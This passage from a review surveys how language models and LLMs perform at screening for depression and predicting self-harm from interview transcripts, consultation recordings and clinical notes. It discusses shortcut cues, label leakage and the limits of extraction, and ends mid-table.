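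The system had a high AUROC of 0.89, but at the usual cut-off of 10 it identified only 59% of the people who screened positive and 90% of those who screened negative. It missed so many positives because its estimates were too close to the middle of the scale. It overestimated people who scored 0 to 4 by 2.4 points on average and underestimated those who scored 10 to 19 by about the same amount. A lower cut-off would identify more people, but choosing one reliably requires more data. On the 56 interviews used for development, the AUROC was only 0.76.

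Tang and colleagues trained their system on these interviews. An LLM can rate a transcript without such training, but the result depends heavily on how the user sets it up. Lin gave the DAIC-WOZ transcripts to 11 open models and varied the instructions, answer format and scoring method, for a total of 880 combinations. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75. Some combinations flagged either everybody or nobody.

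Even among combinations with an AUROC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random gave opposite decisions on 40% of participants. Some of the causes had nothing to do with depression. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points.

Resetting each combination's threshold with questionnaire scores from 40 participants raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement. That accuracy is only five percentage points higher than labelling nobody as depressed would achieve. The licence required the transcripts to stay on a local computer, so Lin's largest model had 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models ranked participants better in the study, so the strongest current models, which Lin did not test, might do better still.

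### Rating symptoms as a clinician would

*LlaMADRS*, by Kebe, Girard and colleagues, is closer to clinical practice because its transcripts come from real patients talking to trained raters. It used 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients, each lasting about half an hour. The rater in each session scored the ten MADRS items from 0 to 6, for a maximum total of 60. The researchers then asked 25 open LLMs to score the transcripts, either by giving a total in one step or by rating each item separately so that a program could add the ratings.

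Adding up item scores worked better for every model. The table shows the average error in the total for five of them. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Total in one step | Sum of item scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion, reasoning) | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| QwQ (32 billion, reasoning) | 21.1 | 4.0 |
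| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 13.7 | 8.3 |

Part of the gap for reasoning models comes from the scoring rules. Some models ran out of space before giving an answer, and Kebe and colleagues counted each missing total as an error of 60 points. This happened to QwQ on about 35 of the 541 interviews, which accounts for roughly 4 points of its average error of 21 points. The rest came from bad estimates.

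Kebe and colleagues call an average error below 6 points on the total score acceptable, because a change of that size is unlikely to alter a clinician's interpretation. The equivalent for a single item is 0.6 points, and the models did less well by this measure, with a lowest average error of 0.74. The researchers class this as moderate, but in their conclusion they describe item-level accuracy as clinically acceptable. Totals look better partly because overestimates on some items cancel underestimates on others, which does not help a clinician who wants to know about one particular symptom.

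Some items were much easier to score than others. The larger models were typically off by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on reduced appetite and about 1 point on apparent sadness. Patients can say that they have lost their appetite, but raters judge apparent sadness largely from the face and posture, which a transcript leaves out.

The researchers tested when prompts and reasoning help by comparing the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen 3 Next, an 80-billion-parameter model. When the prompt defined each score and gave worked examples, the average item error was 0.88 for the standard version and 0.89 for the reasoning version. Without the definitions and examples, the errors rose to 1.15 and 0.97. Reasoning therefore helped mainly when the prompt lacked this guidance, and the guidance improved the standard version more than reasoning did. A companion paper on the same interviews, *Evaluating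 Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Depression Assessment from Clinical Interviews*, concludes that the scoring criteria produced most of the benefit and the examples added very little.

Training a model on similar interviews can still work better than careful prompting. Fodor and colleagues, who work for the clinical-trial company Clario, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller transformer, on 1,100 of 1,602 interviews from depression trials. RoBERTa's average error on the total score was 3.0 points, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4.1 and 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were prompted but not trained on the interviews. However, GPT-4.1 ranked patients more accurately on most individual symptoms.

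An error of 3 points is still too large for some purposes, such as identifying interviews that the human rater scored badly. Fodor and colleagues tried to do this by comparing the rater's scores with those of expert reviewers. Their program caught about 24 of 30 problem interviews and wrongly flagged 12 of 275 sound ones. When they used RoBERTa's scores instead of the reviewers', it caught about 8 and wrongly flagged 36.

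LLMs can also come close to psychiatrists in other languages, at least with some help. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, Kim, Son and colleagues compared three commercial models with psychiatrists who had interviewed 101 cancer patients and rated 39 items. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. A second psychiatrist who re-rated 30 of the interviews reached 0.91. Two of the three models tended to rate symptoms as more severe than the psychiatrists did.

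Reviewers attributed 39% of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the psychiatrists about whether a symptom was clinically significant to the patient's ambiguous speech, so better software would not resolve all the differences. However, assistants had corrected the transcripts by hand, and the prompts included the passages that the psychiatrists had marked for each symptom. Software working alone would have to find those passages itself.

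In all three studies, a trained person had already asked about the symptoms and scored the answers. The models reproduced that judgement fairly well, which could make them useful as a second opinion, but screening takes place before anyone has made such an assessment.

### Ordinary consultations

Chen and colleagues came much closer to that situation. They used visits recorded between 2002 and 2006 at 12 primary care clinics around Puget Sound, in Washington State, as part of a trial of communication training for doctors. They kept the 1,108 visits with usable audio and a PHQ-9 score. In 253 of these (23%), the patient scored 10 or more.

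The researchers used GPT-OSS 120B, an open LLM that they could run without sending recordings to an outside company. They told it to act as an experienced psychiatrist and estimate the probability that the patient was at high risk of depression, and gave it no examples. Its AUROC was 0.774, only slightly better than the 0.742 of a logistic regression on LIWC word counts, but the researchers tried only one prompt and one LLM.

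At the threshold the researchers chose, the LLM flagged 74% of the patients who had screened positive, and 40% of the patients it flagged had screened positive. It would flag about 470 of the 1,108 patients, 187 correctly and about 283 wrongly, and would miss 66. Results at a new clinic would probably be somewhat worse, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same visits.

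Chen and colleagues compare these figures favourably with an earlier meta-analysis, in which primary care doctors caught about 50% of depression cases and 42% of the patients they identified as depressed had depression. But the doctors in that analysis saw different patients and were judged against different reference standards, so the comparison does not show that the LLM would have caught cases that the doctors in these recordings missed.

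The LLM identified depressed patients about as well from the words of the doctor and other staff alone (AUROC 0.743) as from the patients' words alone (0.736).

The word-count model's AUROC, by contrast, fell from 0.742 on whole conversations to 0.557 on patients' speech alone and 0.534 on staff speech alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors mirror the language of depressed patients, so the signal appears only when both sides are included. A difference in how the texts were processed seems at least as likely an explanation. Among patients who screened negative, positive words make up 13.2% of the patients' speech but 2.9% of the whole conversation. Patients produced over 40% of the text, so the two figures cannot come from the same kind of count.

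The LLM's result on staff speech does not depend on those counts and has at least three possible explanations. Doctors may have noticed symptoms during the visit and asked about them, or they may have known about the depression beforehand. Patients also completed the PHQ-9 during the visit, so any discussion of their answers would have put the reference standard into the transcript.

### The interviewer shortcut

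Research interviews show more clearly how an interviewer's questions can reveal what a model is meant to predict. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of model on DAIC-WOZ, each once with only the participants' answers and once with only Ellie's prompts. One was a Longformer, a transformer built for long texts, and the other was a graph model, which learns from the links between words and the interviews they occur in. The researchers tested the models on 35 interviews, 12 of them with people in the depressed group.

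Both models did better on the prompts than on the answers. The Longformer's F1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups, was 0.72 on the answers and 0.84 on the prompts. The graph model's was 0.85 on the answers and 0.88 on the prompts. When the researchers counted someone as depressed only if both versions of the graph model gave that result, the F1 reached 0.90, the highest anyone had reported for this collection using text alone.

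Ellie asked some participants, "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" If they said no, the interview usually moved on. If they said yes, she might ask how long ago, whether they still went to therapy and, if not, why they had stopped. Deleting the participant's "yes" does not remove the information, because the follow-up question reveals it. A model can pick out depressed participants just by learning that "how long ago" tends to occur in their interviews.

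The graph model trained on Ellie's prompts did focus on this part of the interview, while the one trained on participants' answers used words from throughout the conversation. Burdisso and colleagues also trained the Longformer on each half of Ellie's prompts separately. It scored 0.84 with the second half, which contained most of the questions about mental health, and 0.60 with the first. Its score with all the prompts was also 0.84.

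An interviewer's follow-up questions about a past diagnosis are a poor basis for screening. Someone who recovered years ago could prompt the same questions as someone who is ill now. A person with severe depression that no clinician has noticed would answer "no" when asked about a diagnosis, and the transcript would then lack the model's main clue.

The test was small, though. The published F1 scores imply that the graph model made five mistakes on the answers and four on the prompts, a difference of one interview, and that the Longformer made nine on the answers and five on the prompts. Ellie's prompts therefore contain a strong signal, but these results are weak evidence that it is stronger than the signal in the answers.

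Watawana and colleagues repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ and extended it to E-DAIC and ANDROIDS, a collection of interviews with 116 Italian speakers whose diagnoses came from clinicians. They also used test interviews that had not been used to choose the models. The table gives the average F1 for the two groups.

| Interviews | Longformer, answers | Longformer, questions | Graph model, answers | Graph model, questions |
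|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| E-DAIC, development | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, held-out test | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The Italian result is the most striking because the depressed participants could be identified almost perfectly from the interviewers' words alone, even though the interviewers had been told to say as little as possible. The graph model relied on questions about family, work and the previous week. The interviewers may have known which participants were patients and spoken to them differently, but the study doesn't establish this.

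On the held-out DAIC-WOZ interviews, the Longformer scored higher on the answers (0.68) than on the questions (0.53), reversing the effect. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that reads words in context may be less prone to shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the pattern the model learned from Ellie's questions did not hold in the new interviews, and a model that sees only questions has no other information to use.

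The graph model still scored slightly higher on the questions than on the answers, but both scores fell sharply, from 0.88 to 0.62 on the questions and from 0.85 to 0.59 on the answers. High scores on the development interviews are therefore a poor guide to performance on new people, whether or not the model uses a shortcut.

The held-out results for E-DAIC are also mixed. The Longformer scored 0.56 on the questions and 0.40 on the answers. The graph model's F1 for the depressed group alone was higher on the answers (0.47) than on the questions (0.33).

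Two newer studies help show when the shortcut matters. Lin gave LLMs only Ellie's side of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, without training them on the collection, and the median AUROC was just 0.59. This suggests that models learn much of the shortcut during training, when they can pick up which of Ellie's few prompts go with high scores. Doctors in real consultations speak freely and may name the illness or the treatment, which an LLM can understand without such training. That could explain why an LLM without it reached 0.743 on the speech of clinic staff.

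Tang and colleagues found that their system did worse on E-DAIC when they left the interviewer's speech in. With text alone, the average error rose from 3.4 to 3.8 points. But E-DAIC transcripts are supposed to contain only the participant's side, and the filter removed a median of just 8% of the turns. It probably removed stray fragments, so the result is weak evidence of how a full set of questions would affect the error, and it may not contradict the other studies.

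Models may also use shortcuts other than the interviewers' questions. The number of times a participant spoke weakly predicted PHQ-8 scores. Tang and colleagues showed that some models given only sound or video could detect the length of the interview from the blank padding that software adds to shorter recordings. These models' apparent success came largely from detecting length this way, and they did no better than chance when the researchers hid the padding.

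### When a clinician's questions are legitimate evidence

Deleting everything the clinician says would avoid the most obvious shortcut, but it would also remove useful information. An answer such as "most nights, yes" can't be interpreted without the question. Clinicians also sometimes describe what they see, as in "You seem close to tears today", which could supply some of the evidence on apparent sadness that the LlaMADRS transcripts lacked.

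A doctor who asks, "How are you getting on with the sertraline?" probably already knows about the patient's depression, because sertraline is an antidepressant. The question is useful context for the patient's reply if a model is tracking how severe the depression is. But flagging the visit because of this question doesn't help find unrecognised depression.

A clinician's question is evidence about the patient's present condition if it responds to something the patient has just said or done, but it repeats an earlier conclusion if it comes from the medical record. The wording may be the same in both cases. For example, "How has your mood been?" could follow a long sigh or a glance at the list of diagnoses.

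The primary care data fit both explanations, even when timing is considered. The LLM's AUROC was 0.587 on the first 128 tokens of staff speech and 0.675 on the first 128 tokens of patient speech. By the end of the visit, staff speech was as informative as the patient's. Doctors may have gradually noticed that something was wrong, or they may have dealt with the new complaint first and reached the known depression later.

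Using only the patient's words does not fully solve the problem either. In one DAIC-WOZ interview, the participant describes being sent as a child to a therapist, then a psychologist, then a psychiatrist. A model could learn to look for those words as easily as it learned to look for Ellie's follow-up questions.

Research interviews can be designed to avoid much of this. Zhu and colleagues used interviews in which 553 adults answered the same five main questions in the same order, so those questions could not reveal who was ill. They covered the previous day, a recent difficulty, how the person had coped with it, another unpleasant event and a good one. The diagnoses came from a separate structured interview.

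Doctors cannot run ordinary consultations from a script, so researchers would have to choose the patients more carefully. They could leave out anyone with a recorded diagnosis of depression or a current antidepressant prescription, then check how many of the remaining cases the doctor had missed and the software had caught. Chen and colleagues included every patient with usable audio and a PHQ-9 score, and did not report which cases the doctors had recognised. The doctors may have already known that most of the 187 patients the LLM correctly flagged were depressed, or only a few.

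## Screening from interview notes and health records

A clinical note summarizes a much longer conversation. The clinician chooses what to keep and puts much of it into professional terms. Suppose a patient says, "Sometimes I think they'd all be better off without me, but I'd never do anything." One doctor might write "passive suicidal ideation, no plan" and another "no suicidal intent". A third, who is mainly worried about the patient's blood pressure, might leave it out. Software that reads only the notes gets a different text in each case and cannot recover what the patient said.

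Doctors and patients often disagree about symptoms. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, cite a study of more than 2,000 primary care patients in which doctors had diagnosed depression in only 37.7% of those with high PHQ-9 scores. Doctors and patients agreed on individual symptoms only slightly more often than chance. Part of the gap is expected, since a high score is not a diagnosis. But software that screens doctors' notes has only the doctor's account of the symptoms.

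Notes also contain information that a transcript lacks. A clinician may record that a patient moved slowly or that their sister was worried, and a health record can cover decades.

### Extracting, identifying and predicting

Extraction means finding a symptom or diagnosis that a clinician has written down. The reference standard is usually another person's reading of the same note. A high score therefore shows that the software's findings closely match a human reader's, but not whether the clinician was right about the patient.

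Identification means finding people who have a disorder that nobody has coded. Sometimes this is little more than extraction, as when a doctor writes "clearly depressed, declines treatment" but never enters the code. It is much harder when the doctor has not noticed the depression. Checking the result properly requires assessing the patient.

Screening models may predict a later diagnosis or an episode of self-harm, such as an overdose. A diagnosis depends both on the illness and on whether a clinician recognises it. That recognition matters much less for an overdose, although records miss people who never go to hospital.

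### What a keyword search finds in one note

Suppose a doctor wrote the note below in March 2026, after seeing a 41-year-old woman about back pain. The doctor copied the last line from a note from November 2025.

| Line in the note | Keyword match | Person | Time | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not sleeping for 3 weeks, tearful in clinic. ?reaction to redundancy" | None | Patient | Now | Symptoms definite, cause uncertain |
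| "Denies suicidal thoughts" | "suicidal" | Patient | Now | Negated |
| "Mother had bipolar disorder" | "bipolar" | Mother | Past | Definite |
| "Postnatal depression 2014, full recovery" | "depression" | Patient | 2014 | Definite |
| "Depression screen: ☐ positive ☐ negative" | "depression" | Patient | Now | Unknown, as neither box has a tick |
| "Low mood for 2 months, start sertraline" | "low mood" | Patient | November 2025 | Definite then, unknown now |

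A search for "depression", "low mood", "bipolar" and "suicidal" produces five matches, none of which establishes a current symptom. It misses the first line, which contains the only clear evidence of one. A program that counted matches would rank this woman above a patient whose doctor had written only "low mood today".

A template line that the software inserts into every note is harmless because it is the same for everyone. But if doctors open a form only when they suspect depression, a model can learn to use the form's presence as a sign of the illness, whatever the answers on it. If a sentence is copied into six notes, a program that counts mentions will treat one observation as six.

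### Assigning a person, a time and a degree of certainty

Software first has to recognise that "not sleeping", "insomnia" and a local abbreviation refer to the same symptom. Many systems do this by matching phrases to a standard medical vocabulary. They then determine who the mention is about, when the symptom applied and how sure the clinician was.

The oldest method uses written rules. A program called NegEx looks for phrases such as "denies" or "no evidence of" and marks the medical terms near them as negated. ConText uses similar rules to identify when a condition occurred and who had it, so it assigns the diagnosis in "mother had bipolar disorder" to the mother. It is hard to tell where a phrase stops applying. In "denies low mood, sleeping badly", a rule that reached to the end of the sentence would wrongly negate the poor sleep too.

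*Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 101 studies, describes several ways of going beyond such rules. TextHunter combines ConText with a trained sentence classifier and has extracted more than 40 psychiatric symptoms with a median precision of 90%, so about one in ten of its findings is wrong for a typical symptom. Precision does not measure how many symptoms TextHunter misses. Another system uses a fine-tuned transformer to label each finding as current, past or absent, and to identify whether it concerns the patient or a relative.

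An LLM can fill in the same fields from written instructions. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, suggest asking for a score from −3 (strong evidence against) to +3 (strong evidence for) instead of a yes-or-no answer. They point out that a yes-or-no label can hide the difference between suicidal thoughts that resolved long ago and an active plan. A single score can hide a similar difference, because a well-documented episode from 2014 could score +3 even though it is over. Separate fields for time and certainty would avoid this.

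Template fields and copied text need other checks. Software can ignore headings with no answer, provided that the tick boxes are preserved when the hospital exports its notes as plain text. It can also compare each sentence with earlier notes and date it to its first appearance, which would put the woman's low mood in November. But clinicians sometimes copy a sentence because it is still true, and it is rarely possible to tell from the text alone whether they did so for that reason.

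Notes drafted by AI may introduce more errors. Rao and colleagues list a small study of 20 psychiatric discharge summaries written by GPT-4, 40% of which contained invented content. Once a clinician has signed such a summary, an extraction program cannot distinguish an invented symptom from a real one.

### How accurate extraction is

Rao and colleagues reviewed studies published between January 2021 and December 2025, all of which used English-language notes. Hand-written rules, which are easy to inspect and need few labelled notes, remain common. Rules were used alone in 36 studies and combined with machine learning in 34. Another 15 studies used deep learning, 10 used older kinds of machine learning and 6 used LLMs. Only one of the data sources was a public database, and 24 of the studies used records from a single organisation, the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust. The reviewers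 did not assess the studies' risk of bias, so the review is more reliable on which methods researchers have tried than on how well those methods work.

*Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests, in which 11 open LLMs looked for mentions of 109 psychiatric symptoms and related concepts in 358 documents from a Colombian hospital. Clinicians had labelled these documents, and another 1,477 for training. The table gives the average F1 across concepts for four of the models. The last column covers only the 97 concepts that were common enough in both hospitals' test documents.

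| Model | Instructions only | With up to five examples | After training | Second hospital, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-small (24 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Aya (35 billion) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Aya (8 billion) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Without training on this task, the models flagged far too much. The smaller Aya model found 89% of the mentions, but only 13% of its flags were correct. Training fixed most of this, and larger models did better on the 309 documents from the second hospital. Still, the best LLMs did little better than an older program based on fixed patterns, which had scored 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covered. None of the LLMs is newer than early 2025, and their original training data may have included little Spanish, so current models would probably need less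 task-specific training.

Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested only whether the models could find mentions of symptoms. The models did not have to work out whether a symptom was negated, in the past or a relative's, and the researchers warn against treating the raw output as a list of current symptoms. A system with a perfect score could still list suicidal thoughts and bipolar disorder for the woman with back pain.

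The timing of an illness is difficult to extract from clinical records. In *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2026) trained four small LLMs on 500 summaries from a hospital in Taiwan. The models first labelled each sentence with any event and date it contained, then used the labelled sentences to reconstruct the course of the illness. On single sentences, the best model's F1 was 0.93 for symptoms or episodes and 0.94 for hospital stays. On whole summaries, the best results were much lower, at 77% correct for the date of the first episode, 69% for the number of psychiatric admissions and 62% for the number of episodes.

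The summaries averaged 26 sentences, so small errors add up. Counting episodes also requires judgement, because "worse again in May" could describe a new episode or the same one. The scoring was strict, and an answer of "2010" counted as wrong if the correct answer was March 2010. People find some of this hard too. The two annotators' agreement on vague expressions such as "in recent years" was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers tested the models only on notes from the same hospital, so results elsewhere could be worse.

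After a program extracts a term, the term still has to be classified by the kind of problem it represents. In *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models* (2025), Cardamone, Olfson and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 846 mental health terms into 42 categories. Its agreement with two clinicians was 0.62 on the same scale. It classified "cutting" as injury instead of self-harm, and put only 3 of 12 terms for suicidal behaviour in the right category. GPT-4 was given each term without the surrounding note, which made "cutting" more ambiguous than usual.

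Moving a method to another hospital can reduce its performance more than any of this. Rao and colleagues list a study that extracted suicidality from the notes of people with eating disorders, 420 in London and 1,126 in New York. They give two F1 scores for each site's method, 0.85 and 0.68 for London's and 0.87 and 0.72 for New York's. The first score is probably from the method's own site and the second from the other site. If so, each method's F1 score was at least 0.15 lower at the other site, although both hospitals' notes were in English.

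### Did notes double the number of self-harm cases?

The strongest argument for reading notes is that codes leave out much of the information. MOSAIC-NLP, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, looked for psychiatric side effects of the asthma drug montelukast. In a conference poster, *The Importance of Information Extraction from Unstructured Clinical Data in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues, 2025), the team reported that adding notes doubled the number of suicidality and self-harm events identified.

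In *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation* (Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues, 2026), insurance claims and coded records alone showed that 3,280 of 71,620 patients (4.6%) had a self-harm event after starting treatment. Adding notes raised the figure to 6,348 of 71,244 (8.9%). The two groups differ slightly because the researchers matched patients separately for each analysis. Some problems appeared only in the notes, including hallucinations in 2,304 patients and irritability in 921.

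The number of patients nearly doubled, but "self-harm" here includes suicidal thoughts as well as attempts. Clinicians often write about such thoughts without entering a code for them, so thoughts may account for most of the increase. The paper does not give separate figures for thoughts and attempts.

A single mention was enough to count if the software marked it as present with at least 50% confidence. The researchers left out mentions marked as possible and report an error rate of 2% or less for the relevant terms. If 2% of flagged mentions were wrong, false alarms would explain little of the increase. The error rate per patient could be higher, though, because the software has more chances to make a mistake when a patient has many notes.

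Jaffe and colleagues checked the software against how people read the notes, not against assessments of patients. The result is good evidence that codes miss much of what clinicians write down. It does not show that the software found suicidal patients whom clinicians had overlooked, because clinicians had written every mention the software counted.

### When the label is the clinician's own conclusion

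Suppose a man complains of tiredness in January, and his doctor writes "?depression, review in a month". In February the doctor prescribes sertraline, and in March enters a code for depression. Researchers label the man as depressed because of the code, then train a model on his notes for the whole year. The label is circular because the model can classify him correctly by detecting "?depression" or "sertraline", which the doctor wrote while reaching that diagnosis.

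A circular label also penalises a model for finding cases that doctors missed. If 100 patients have depression but doctors have coded only 50 of them, a model that correctly flags all 100 gets an F1 of 0.67 against the codes, because half of its flags count as false alarms. A model that flags only the coded 50 gets 1.00, so researchers who compared the two by F1 would choose the one that finds none of the missed cases.

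The clearest measurements of this kind of problem come from general hospitals. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital across 422,534 admissions, using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. Three kinds of model had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. But hospital staff finalise these codes after the patient has left or died, so nobody could have used such a model at the bedside. The strongest predictors included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care. The researchers also examined 92 published studies that predicted outcomes within an admission, and found that 37 had used codes in this way.

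Information recorded early enough to use in a prediction can still mainly reflect what clinicians think. A doctor who orders an urgent scan is already worried, for example, so the order is informative even before the result arrives. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, including charges from the first day but no test results. The AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to that of published models that used the full record.

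Psychiatry is probably more exposed to this problem, because there is no blood test or scan for depression to check the clinician's opinion against. The review *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety* warns that a model using referrals, medication and clinicians' concerns "may predict documentation rather than illness". It recommends comparing such models with a few obvious predictors, such as previous episodes and the clinician's judgement. A clinic has little reason to use a model that does no better than these.

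Changing the label used to define depression can change what a model learns, even when its overall accuracy is similar. Tonge and Adams trained decision trees on coded data from 644,387 adults. One tree was trained on clinicians' codes for depression, one on PHQ-9 scores of 26 or 27, and one on cases where the two agreed. The AUROCs were all between 0.62 and 0.64, but anxiety was the only consistently important predictor. Demographic features had much more influence when the label was the clinician's code. The PHQ-9 cut-off was extreme, and the usual one of 10 might have given different results.

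### Safeguards and what they leave unsolved

The simplest safeguard is to use only notes written before the first diagnosis. In the example above, stopping just before the March code would still leave "?depression" and the prescription in the data. Stopping before January would remove both, along with the man's first complaint of tiredness and perhaps most of the evidence of illness. The first code in one hospital's records may also come years after a diagnosis elsewhere. Patients without depression need comparable cut-off dates too, or a model could separate the groups by the length of their records.

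Dates in a health record can be misleading. For example, US hospitals mark some diagnoses as present on admission, but Ramadan and colleagues point out that staff add this mark after assigning the diagnosis codes. The researchers recommend setting the prediction time in advance and using only information already stored in the computer system by then.

A second safeguard is to delete diagnostic terms such as "depression" and "MDD". This stops a model from using the stated diagnosis, but a mention of the antidepressant sertraline, a referral for therapy or a sudden series of questions about sleep can still point to it. *Label leakage unmasked*, a study of autism screening, lists treatment decisions among the ways information about the label can reach a model. As with interviewers' questions in transcripts, deleting every trace of the clinician's suspicion would also delete real evidence, because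 a clinician who suspects depression writes more about the patient's mood.

Using a different label from the record helps less than it seems to. *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* replaced diagnosis codes with antidepressant prescriptions or referrals to a mental health professional, and its models' accuracy did not change. Codes, prescriptions and referrals all depend on a clinician suspecting a problem, so all three would miss a patient whose depression nobody had noticed.

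Of these safeguards, only independent assessment corrects the label. Researchers would interview a sample of patients, including some the software had not flagged, without looking at their records, and would report results separately for patients with no previous diagnosis. This is expensive because, if 5% of undiagnosed patients have depression, finding 50 cases takes about 1,000 interviews. The patients who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse.

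Software that screens notes cannot detect symptoms that nobody recorded, even if every label is correct. If the doctor never asked about mood, the notes of a depressed patient and a healthy one may be nearly identical. Clinicians also document some groups of patients less fully than others. A questionnaire, by contrast, can pick up symptoms that the doctor has not noticed.

### Predicting crises and self-harm

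Predicting an event such as a suicide attempt avoids some of this circularity, because the event is more than a clinician's opinion. But one attempt can generate codes at several later appointments, so a model may appear to predict a new attempt when it has only found an earlier code for the same one. *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* proposes distinguishing attempts by the clinical setting and the time between codes, and warns that models that use codes for past attempts as predictors may otherwise look better than they are.

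Rao and colleagues list two large forecasting studies. One combined notes with coded data from 59,750 NHS patients to predict mental health crises, with an AUROC of 0.865. The other predicted suicide after discharge among 448,788 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.78.

When an event is rare, a model with an AUROC of about 0.76 still produces many false alarms. If 20 of 10,000 discharged patients later die by suicide, such a model might flag 10 of them and wrongly flag 15% of the other patients. The clinic would then have a list of 1,507 people, about 1 in 150 of whom would die by suicide. Only a trial can establish whether acting on such a list saves lives.

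Rao and colleagues give no results from a second organisation for either study. They also cite a psychosis risk calculator that uses symptoms extracted from notes. Its developers tested it by "internal-external validation", which usually means leaving out one part of a dataset at a time, such as a district, and testing on that part. This is a harder test than a random split, but easier than testing at an unrelated hospital with its own templates and abbreviations.

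In the closest thing to a test at a second hospital, researchers developed a neural network using data from 54,915 patients at one hospital and 1,991 at another. It screens notes for several kinds of current substance misuse at once, rather than predicting a future event. Rao and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.88 for alcohol misuse and 0.94 for opioid misuse, but do not say which hospital these figures come from. Misuse may be easier to detect than depression because clinicians tend to record drinking and drug use plainly.

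## What text models know and do not know about psychiatry

A common criticism of screening software is that it has limited domain knowledge. This can refer to four kinds of knowledge:

- **Clinical language.** "Early morning waking" in a note and "I'm up at four every day" in an interview describe the same symptom.
- **Diagnostic rules.** Each disorder requires certain symptoms for a certain time, and a clinician has to consider other explanations.
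- **Local practice.** "PD" might usually mean personality disorder at one hospital and panic disorder at another.
- **The particular patient.** Someone may have a thyroid disease, or may have had a manic episode ten years ago.

Textbooks and manuals cover clinical language and diagnostic rules, so better models can learn them. Local practice rarely appears in published text, but a hospital can supply examples of it. But even a perfect model cannot recover a fact about the patient if the text contains neither the fact nor any clue to it.

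### One transcript and the criteria for a depressive episode

Suppose a man says this to a nurse:

> "I've been really low for about a month, since they cut my hours. I can't be bothered with anything. I've even stopped going to the football. I'm awake at four every morning, so I'm shattered, and I have to read every email three times. My jeans are falling off me. I've used up all my sick days. A couple of beers helps me drop off. It's odd, because last spring I hardly slept for a week and felt fantastic. I painted the whole house."

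Under the DSM, a major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and at least one must be low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment and must not result from a substance or medical condition. Someone with a past episode of mania, or of its milder form hypomania, can still have a depressive episode, but the diagnosis is then generally a bipolar disorder rather than major depressive disorder.

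| Criterion | Evidence in the transcript | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | "Really low for about a month" | Stated |
| Loss of interest | "Can't be bothered with anything" | Stated |
| Sleep problems | Awake at four every morning | Stated |
| Tiredness | "Shattered" | Stated |
| Poor concentration | Rereads emails | Inferable |
| Change in weight or appetite | Loose jeans | Inferable, unless he is dieting |
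| Slowed or restless movement | None | Absent |
| Worthlessness or guilt | None | Absent |
| Thoughts of death or suicide | None | Absent |
| At least two weeks | A month of low mood | Stated for mood, inferable for the rest |
| Distress or impairment | No sick days left | Inferable |
| Past mania or hypomania | A week of little sleep, high mood and decorating | Inferable as a possibility |
| Substances | "A couple of beers" | Partly stated; the amount and any drugs or medicines are absent |
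| Medical cause | None | Absent |

The man states four symptoms and implies two more, either of which would bring the total to five. A model with a poor grasp of everyday language might not recognize that his loose jeans suggest weight loss, and one that only counted symptoms might stop at five and ignore what happened last spring. Better models can avoid both mistakes.

"Absent" here means the transcript contains no evidence either way. The nurse may not have asked about suicidal thoughts, so a system that scored the item as zero would be recording that the patient had none without any evidence. A good system would report a possible depressive episode and list what to ask about next, starting with suicidal thoughts, last spring and the drinking. It could also suggest a thyroid test, but it could not know the result.

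### More training on clinical or mental health text

Researchers can add domain knowledge to a transformer by continuing its training on text from the field, again hiding words and having the model predict them. This can teach it that "anhedonia" and "nothing is fun any more" occur in similar contexts. It teaches diagnostic rules less directly, because predicting a hidden word seldom requires counting symptoms or weeks.

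The extra text may not help if it differs too much from the text the model will read. The *StressRoBERTa* study described earlier also compared its model with six others. The researchers fine-tuned all seven with the same settings to recognise tweets in which people reported their own chronic stress.

| Model | Extra training text | F1 |
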